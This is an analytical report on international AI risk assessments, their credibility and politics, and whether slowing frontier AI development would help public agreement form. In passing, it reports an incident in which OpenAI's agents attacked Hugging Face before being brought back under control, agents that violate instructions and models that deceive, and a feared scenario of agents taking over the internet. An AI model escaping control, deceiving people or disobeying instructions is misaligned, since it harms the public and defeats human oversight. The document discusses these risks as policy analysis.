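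The report is more credible because its contributors disagree about AI's risks. Its advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. Broad participation also helped protect the ozone assessment of the mid-1980s from attack. But Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, has also warned of extinction, so critics can accuse him of having prejudged the question. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has called such fears "complete B.S."

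The report's dependence on AI companies is a more serious weakness. Developers know what data they used, what problems arose in training and how their models performed in private tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. They also have models more capable than any they have released. Joe Farman's team could measure ozone over Antarctica without a chemical company's permission, but Bengio's team often has to rely on what developers choose to publish. People who think the report exaggerates the risks and people who think it understates them therefore both have grounds to doubt it.

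The report draws legitimacy from the support of countries that disagree on many other issues. China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Ukraine all nominated members of the advisory panel for the second edition, but the United States was not on the list of nominating countries.

### The American position

The 2025 edition named the US Department of Commerce. American officials commented on drafts of the 2026 edition, but the US government declined to sign the final version and has not publicly explained why. It may have disliked the findings, or it may have been withdrawing from international commitments in general, as it also left the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

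The Trump administration had already shown little enthusiasm for international work on AI safety. Vice-President JD Vance told the 2025 summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", Axios (2025) reports. The United States then declined to sign the summit's non-binding declaration, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts* (2025). In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. But the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82* also reports that the United States and China agreed that month to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits.

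The American refusal to sign the report had little effect on its text, since researchers at American universities and companies still worked on it. The refusal could matter more for public opinion. If Trump's supporters know the report mainly as something he rejected, they will have a political reason to doubt it, as Republicans came to have with the IPCC. An American signature would have made it harder to doubt the report on political grounds.

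So far, there is little sign that the report has reached many voters. News organisations have covered it well beyond the countries that build the most advanced systems. In Kenya, for example, The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* described the report's release at Daystar University. This coverage gave people a chance to hear of the report, but it does not show how many did. The main American polls on AI have measured worry, trust and support for regulation, and people can hold these views without knowing that any assessment exists. The polls therefore cannot be used to calculate the report's lag, even by awareness, the easiest measure to satisfy. A pollster could measure awareness with one question, as Morning Consult did within a week of the IPCC's August 2021 report.

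### The United Nations panel

The UN has set up a panel that can claim broader legitimacy. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations, although the United States voted against the list of members the following February. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms independently of governments and companies, according to *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, a Reuters article in Hong Kong's *The Standard*. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Because he also leads the International AI Safety Report, agreement between the two assessments is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were fully separate.

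The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 covers much more than the International AI Safety Report, including human rights, culture, education and farming. The panel mainly warns that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's capabilities. It also describes an "evidence challenge" that is essentially the evidence dilemma. Rudaw quotes the panel as writing, "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions." Days after publication, the UN brought all 193 member states together in Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

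The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that Ressa told reporters the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus. But the panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement, according to UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* criticises the panel for smoothing over its disagreements and noting only that "no member endorses every point". That phrase doesn't show whether one member objected to a detail or half of them objected to a main finding. The article argues that climate scientists had to earn trust by being open about how they worked, and that the panel must do the same.

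The panel's procedures are also unsettled. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that governments left detailed rules out of the founding resolution because they could not agree on them. By contrast, the IPCC's member governments meet to set its rules on matters such as conflicts of interest and how reports are prepared.

Like the International AI Safety Report, the panel is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. But at the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "Do not wait." The National reports that the panel also urged governments to strengthen international cooperation and invest in technical expertise. People who distrust the UN may therefore hear the science and the political appeal as one message.

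### Ozone, climate and AI compared

Scientists' methods are only one reason why earlier assessments led to agreement. The table compares the conditions in which the three series have worked.

| Condition | Ozone | Climate | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable harm | Loss over Antarctica reported in 1985 and over populated areas in 1988 | Warming measured worldwide | Fraud, fake sexual images and cyberattacks documented; no irreversible loss of control observed |
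| Expert agreement | On eventual loss by the late 1970s; on its size much later | 90–100% of climate scientists accept the human cause | Broad on present abilities and misuse; very limited on loss of control |
| Substitutes | Cheap for sprays; developed later for other uses | Available for many uses, often costly to adopt | Safeguards and more limited systems, which may be less useful |
| Number of producers | 38 makers of CFCs | Coal, oil and gas producers in many countries | A few leading developers, mostly American and Chinese |
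| Government support | Treaty with binding limits in 1987 | Governments approve IPCC summaries; the United States left the Paris Agreement in 2026 | More than 30 countries and organisations nominated advisers; the United States did not back the 2026 report |

AI most resembles the ozone case in its small number of producers. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. The two countries accounted for 88% of the total. Companies, not universities or governments, produced 91% of notable models, according to Phillips (2026), in *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI*. Pieter Winsemius remarked that the world's CFC makers could all fit in one room, and the leading AI developers could too. But a government could stop a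 CFC factory's output by closing it, whereas copies of an open-weight model keep working even if the company that made it is shut down.

Finding substitutes looks harder for AI than it was for CFCs. Deodorant works just as well with a different propellant, and the companies that sold CFCs could sell the replacement. With AI, the same ability is often both useful and dangerous. A system that finds flaws in software helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them. Bengio and colleagues describe early research on systems that make predictions but do not pursue goals of their own, which might one day replace some AI agents. But companies that made the switch would give up the agents' ability to act for users, which is much of what they sell.

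Politically, AI resembles climate change more than ozone, because restrictions could be costly and the American president opposes them. AI experts also disagree more about the worst outcome than ozone scientists did, and they have nothing comparable to the satellite map of the ozone hole. The report could still help governments agree on fraud, cyberattacks and the testing of new models, but it is much less likely to persuade the public of a danger that its contributors dispute.

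### Should AI assessments copy the IPCC?

The most common objection is that the IPCC is too slow. Its last two synthesis reports came out more than eight years apart, in October 2014 and March 2023. Phillips notes that AI systems' best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, rose from 19% to 88% in a single year. Bengio and colleagues considered research published before December 2025 and described current agents as unable to operate independently for as long as a loss of control would require. Because OpenAI regained control of its agents, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was not a loss of control in the report's sense. Readers would still want that passage updated now, and at the IPCC's interval they would have to wait until 2034.

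This is an argument against the IPCC's timetable, not its other methods. Bengio's team already publishes yearly with updates in between, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans annual reports and short briefs on fast-moving subjects. But frequent publication gives reviewers less time, and the public sees more revisions. When the Academy's estimates of ozone loss rose and then fell, some people took this as a sign that the original warning had been wrong.

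A second objection is that experts who must agree may leave out the worst possibilities. In 2007 the IPCC excluded future rapid changes in ice flow from its projected ranges for sea-level rise because the research was too limited. It explained the omission, but anyone who saw only the figures could miss it. An AI panel that did the same might say least about loss of control, where agreement is weakest and the possible harm greatest. The UN panel's warning about control shows that this need not happen, and experts can also report their disagreements openly, as Bengio and colleagues do. Opponents can then quote the dissenters, and people may conclude that experts agree on less than they do. But experts are divided on loss of control, and suggesting otherwise would mislead the public.

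Governments' power over the text is harder to resolve. If the AI report needed unanimous approval, the United States and China could each block findings about their own companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that an advisory council aim for consensus but be able to amend and approve the UN report by a two-thirds majority, with notes of dissent. No single country could then block a finding. But a government that loses the vote has not accepted the finding, and line-by-line approval is meant mainly to secure that acceptance. Governments could instead leave the text to the scientists and publish a reply to each main finding. That would put their agreement or refusal on record without giving any of them a veto.

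## Would slowing AI development give agreement time to form before views harden?

A slowdown would probably make scientific assessments of AI less out of date, but it would be unlikely to produce public agreement before the parties take sides. A slowdown means any deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier AI development, from a slower release schedule to a full pause. Elections, party leaders and lobbyists would carry on at their usual speed. The argument that a slowdown would help has four premises:

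1. Scientific assessments now trail the technology.
2. A slowdown would let the evidence catch up.
3. Better evidence would lead experts to agree.
4. Their agreement would reach the public before party positions set.

The argument fails if any one of these is false, although a slowdown might still be worthwhile for other reasons.

### What advocates want the time for

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They thought society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with new dangers, improve security and supervise AI more closely (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face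 prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) notes that the signatories accepted that no company could realistically slow down alone.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with countries such as China. Companies would keep training models. Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if researchers used it to make AI systems act as people intend. He also says that society must have a say in how the technology is used, and that pacing would allow more time for public deliberation.

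Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, outlines a law that includes speed limits to stop AI systems from taking over all the work of building their successors. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that AI research should pause as soon as possible.

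These advocates mainly want time for engineering and oversight. Amodei's remark about public deliberation comes closest to the four-premise argument, but he does not claim that deliberation would lead to agreement. A slowdown could therefore give the advocates most of what they want and still leave the public as divided as before.

### How far assessments trail the technology

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report was published too early to cover the attack on Hugging Face that July. Governments move even more slowly. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He points out that AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

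A simple calculation shows what a slowdown would change. If the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every *d* months, it grows between annual reports by a factor of

2^(12/*d*).

Growth since 2024 has been faster than the seven-month doubling that Bengio and colleagues report, so suppose *d* is now four months. Task length then grows 8-fold (2³) between one report and the next. If the pace halves, *d* becomes eight months and task length grows about 2.8-fold (2^1.5).

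Those figures understate how old the evidence can get, because research takes time to reach a report. Suppose a study takes a year to run and publish, and the report appears two months after its cut-off date. Just before the next annual edition comes out, the systems in that study are 26 months old. At the faster pace, agents can by then complete tasks about 90 times as long as those the researchers tested. At half that pace, the tasks are about 9.5 times as long.

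Task length measures capability rather than risk. An agent that can work eight times as long as its predecessor may be safer because it has better safeguards, or far more dangerous because it has crossed some threshold. Task length also does not measure how much evidence is available, which depends on the number of researchers and what companies let them see. Findings also go out of date at different rates. A count of AI-assisted frauds remains useful for years, but a finding that agents cannot yet work alone for long may be wrong within months.

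### Would the evidence catch up?

Slower AI progress could help research more than the halved pace suggests, because some studies take longer than the systems they examine stay relevant. Suppose a programme of experiments takes 24 months, and its results stop being useful once agents can complete tasks ten times as long as at the start. If task length doubles every four months, agents reach that point after about 13 months, so the results always come too late. If it doubles every eight months, they reach it after about 27 months, which leaves about three months when the results are useful. The tenfold limit is invented, but any limit of this kind means that some questions can be answered in time only if AI progress is slower.

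Slower development would also let successive assessments cover similar systems. If three annual reports reached the same conclusion about those systems, readers would have more reason to trust it than if each had covered a technology that had since been replaced.

The effect of a slowdown depends largely on what slows down. If a company delayed its releases but kept developing at full speed, outside researchers would be testing models that fell further and further behind its private ones. In that case, access to the private models would matter more than extra time. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to have the same access as employees, but the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not fully kept this promise, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

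Amodei thinks a pause in 2023, when campaigners first proposed one, would have achieved little because the models of the time could not act as agents or deceive people in any significant way. He compares looking for those dangers in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By contrast, he argues that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. If he is right, a slowdown produces useful evidence only after systems have become capable enough to show the problem, when some of the danger has already arrived.

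### Would experts then agree?

More evidence should settle some disputes. For example, larger trials could measure how much AI helps novices with the laboratory skills needed for biological weapons. Disputes about loss of control are harder to settle because they concern systems that do not exist yet, and slowing development would also delay the evidence about those systems. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, few participants changed their minds after months of argument.

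People who favour slowing down already disagree about how much research is needed. Amodei hopes a year or two will bring large gains. Lifland does not think researchers are that close to knowing, with high confidence, how to ensure that AI far more capable than people acts as intended. Both have access to much the same published evidence, so they disagree partly about how to extrapolate from it.

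Incidents can also convince experts that AI development should slow down, but slower development might delay those incidents. Amodei gives the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons for his proposal; the other is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. If development had been slower, the attack might have come a year or two later, and he might still think his company could manage the risks at its existing pace.

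Some AI incidents could be disasters rather than lessons, and slower development would leave more time to act before one, even if the first warning came later. Amodei worries that such a disaster could come within 6 to 12 months, with a more capable group of agents taking over the entire internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose a minor incident occurs at one level of capability and a disaster becomes possible three doublings later. If capability doubles every four months, people have 12 months to respond to the minor incident. If it doubles every eight months, they have 24.

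### Would agreement reach the public in time?

This is the weakest premise, because slowing AI development would not slow party politics. During the Kyoto debate of 1997, strong supporters of the two parties moved apart on global warming within months. The parties' supporters reversed positions on trusting the government with AI within two years. If development ran at half pace from November 2026 to November 2028, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow 8-fold instead of 64-fold, but voters would still go through the same presidential campaign.

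Party leaders began taking clearer positions during 2026. In November 2025, Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, described worries about AI as "without an anchor in one party". *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) recounts how Democrats won the midterm elections a year later, many after campaigning against technology companies. The chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus said the new Democratic majority in the House must prioritise protecting Americans from "AI billionaires". The Israeli news site ynet (2026), drawing on Politico, reports that the number of Democratic election advertisements mentioning data centres rose from none between 2020 and 2024 to 659 in the 2026 campaign.

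These cues concern data centres and billionaires more than losing control of AI. But a voter who hears one party attack the industry week after week may come to treat every warning about AI as that party's message. That makes climate a discouraging precedent. Scientists had decades to explain their findings after 1979, and the IPCC's reports became steadily more definite, yet Republican belief in climate change fell. More time would help only if something else kept the parties from dividing over AI in the meantime.

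Another difference between AI and climate weakens the whole argument. Climate scientists broadly agreed and the public was slow to notice, but much of the public already worries about AI while experts remain divided on the worst outcomes. In a 2026 election exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. More research might confirm their fears or show that some are exaggerated, so a slowdown meant to spread scientific agreement could end up lowering public concern.

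A slowdown can itself become a partisan issue, as a treaty did in the climate debate. President Trump has rejected the idea, and by September 2026 Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to favour a pause. People who dislike a slowdown may come to doubt the risks used to justify it.

The best argument that slowing development would help is that leaders of both parties would have time to commit themselves jointly before either party sees an advantage in opposition. If both parties endorsed the same finding, attentive voters on each side would have a reason to accept it. A few politicians have already departed from the expected pattern. NDTV Profit reports that Byron Donalds, a Republican elected governor of Florida, supported state AI rules after a group opposed to such rules had spent more than $2 million backing him. However, leaders who wanted to make a joint commitment could do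 so within days. They lack a motive, although the 2026 results may have given Republicans one by showing that closeness to the industry can lose votes.

### How both sides used their time and money

Delay gives opponents time to organise, and the groups that want lighter rules organised quickly. In August 2025 technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aims as light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its lead committee told the US Federal Election Commission that it had raised $50.3 million by the end of 2025. By March 2026 the total was $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance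 Tracker*. Four people gave $75 million of that: the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna.

Supporters of stricter rules set up a rival network, Public First, within months. Its lead super PAC had raised only $4.9 million by the end of September 2026, including $1 million from Amodei, according to Transformer. Most of the money went to an affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that this group raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) notes that Anthropic barred the group from using the company's money on elections.

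Totals for the campaign vary widely. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* repeats figures that CNBC took from official filings. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First* are pages from a tracker of spending for or against named candidates.

| Source | What it covers | For lighter rules | For stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| UA.News | Congressional races, filings to 20 October | About $34m | $39m |
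| Citation Needed | Leading the Future to late November, Public First to late October | $37.3m | $23.3m |
| ynet | Midterm elections | $27.9m | $44.4m |
| NDTV Profit | Midterm elections; the Public First total is its own figure | At least $54m | Over $63m |

The counts cover different groups, dates and kinds of spending, so they cannot be added together. In three of the four counts, the side that wanted stricter rules spent more. The exception compares unequal periods and leaves out other groups on that side. At least on these figures, industry money did not simply overwhelm the case for caution.

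Much of the spending went to one primary election in New York. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written a state law on AI safety, and Public First spent $13 million to $15 million supporting him. Bores lost by 35% to 39%, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a vote against regulation. Both networks then spent much less on the general election, where Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races. Campaign-finance experts told him the groups had realised how unpopular AI was.

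Neither network backed only one party. By Citation Needed's count, Leading the Future spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.3 million supporting Democrats. Excluding its support for Bores, Public First had spent $6.5 million supporting Republicans and about $2.4 million supporting Democrats by late October. The advertisements often didn't mention AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) contrasts one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, with another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Voters could not learn from either ad where the parties stood on AI.

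The donors' other gifts were more partisan. Miller and colleagues report that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in all, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans gave $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns. Democrats could therefore present the industry as allied with Republicans, even though its super PACs supported both parties.

The spending records show how fast lobbyists can organise, but they are limited evidence about how a slowdown would play out. The two networks fought over regulation and the power of the states, and both promote AI. If Congress seriously considered slowing development, companies would have far more to lose, and spending could rise. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million left, according to Stan.

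### Falling behind China

Opponents most often argue that a slowdown would let China take the lead. HR NEWS (2026) reports that in January 2026 Leading the Future's organisers warned lawmakers against "demagoguery that would cause us to fall behind". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

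For a rough estimate of how long the United States could slow down alone, suppose its developers are nine months ahead of China's and the length of the tasks that each country's systems can complete doubles every four months. If the Americans stop completely, China catches up in nine months. If they halve their pace, it takes 18 months, because China gains half a month for every month that passes. In general, a country that halves its pace alone keeps its lead for twice the length of that lead. That might be enough for the year or two that Amodei wants, but not for the many years that Lifland wants, which is why he considers an international agreement necessary.

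The calculation assumes China's pace would not change. But if Chinese companies learn from American models, an American slowdown might slow them too, and American policy could slow them further. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants tighter limits on exports of advanced chips and better protection against the theft and copying of models. Thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. However, export controls also make it easier for Chinese officials to dismiss the safety argument as a pretext, which could make an agreement with them harder to reach.

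The argument about China also affects how voters hear the science. Someone who fears Chinese dominance may see an expert's warning as advice to surrender. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, gives people with the opposite politics a reason for distrust. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for it to slow down. The case for slowing down would probably be more persuasive coming from independent scientists than from a company that might benefit.

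### A pause, a longer slowdown or faster assessments

More frequent assessments could achieve some of the same benefits without a slowdown. The table compares four options, again assuming that task length now doubles every four months and that companies do not make up the lost progress after a pause.

| Option | Growth in task length between reports | Months until a tenfold increase | Months until a 64-fold increase |
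|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace, annual reports | 8-fold | 13 | 24 |
| Six-month pause, annual reports | 2.8-fold in the first year, then 8-fold | 19 | 30 |
| Half pace, annual reports | 2.8-fold | 27 | 48 |
| Present pace, reports every six months | 2.8-fold | 13 | 24 |

Publishing reports twice as often limits how far AI advances between them as much as halving the pace of development would. It needs no agreement with China and gives the parties no new policy to fight over. But it does not help researchers finish a two-year study before its subject is obsolete, and it gives companies no extra time to improve their safeguards. It would also rush reviewers and expose the public to more revisions, though short updates on a few fast-changing findings would limit both problems.

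A six-month pause would move every later date back by six months at most, because companies could spend it collecting chips and ideas and then progress faster. The 24-month research programme described earlier would still finish too late, because the tenfold increase would come after 19 months. A pause could be useful for finishing a particular safety test or, as Lifland suggests, for showing China that the United States is serious about negotiating, but six months is too short to change public opinion much.

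Only the longer slowdown both gives slow research time to finish and substantially delays dangerous capabilities. It is the hardest to achieve, since companies would have to accept limits for years and governments would have to verify compliance. Thezvi doubts that the audits and tests in Amodei's proposed law would constrain companies much, because a company could satisfy their wording without revealing its real problems.

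If the only aim is for the public to accept scientific findings sooner, more frequent assessments are the most practical choice. They cost little, the existing panels could begin at once, and governments could still slow development later. The main argument for a longer slowdown is that it would prevent harm, and its effect on public agreement adds little to that argument.

### Does policy have to wait for the public?

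Governments restricted ozone-depleting chemicals before scientists were certain and while ozone was only a moderate public concern. New York, Colorado and California likewise did not need public understanding to pass laws on AI, as few voters could describe what experts agree on. Two of the legislators responsible for the Colorado and California laws won seats in Congress in 2026.

Congress is a different obstacle, because AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate, a spokesman for Leading the Future told NDTV Profit. In practice, that means votes from both parties. The president can also veto a bill, so a minority can stop a law that most voters want. In a CNBC poll reported by UA.News, 52% of registered voters already favoured a pause until Congress passed rules, but no pause followed. A few Republican senators willing to vote for limits would help more than a further rise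 in public agreement.

Slowing down to let agreement form is also circular, because a slowdown requires a good deal of political agreement before it can begin. "Pacing the Frontier" says that no company could slow down alone, and Amodei says that some forms of coordination between companies need government support. Voluntary steps, such as letting in evaluators, avoid this problem, but they slow development only if companies act on what the evaluators find.

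Public agreement matters more for keeping a policy in place than for starting it. A six-month pause could begin and end between two elections, but a slowdown of more than four years would have to survive at least one presidential election. A new president whose supporters had never accepted the reasons for the slowdown could end it.
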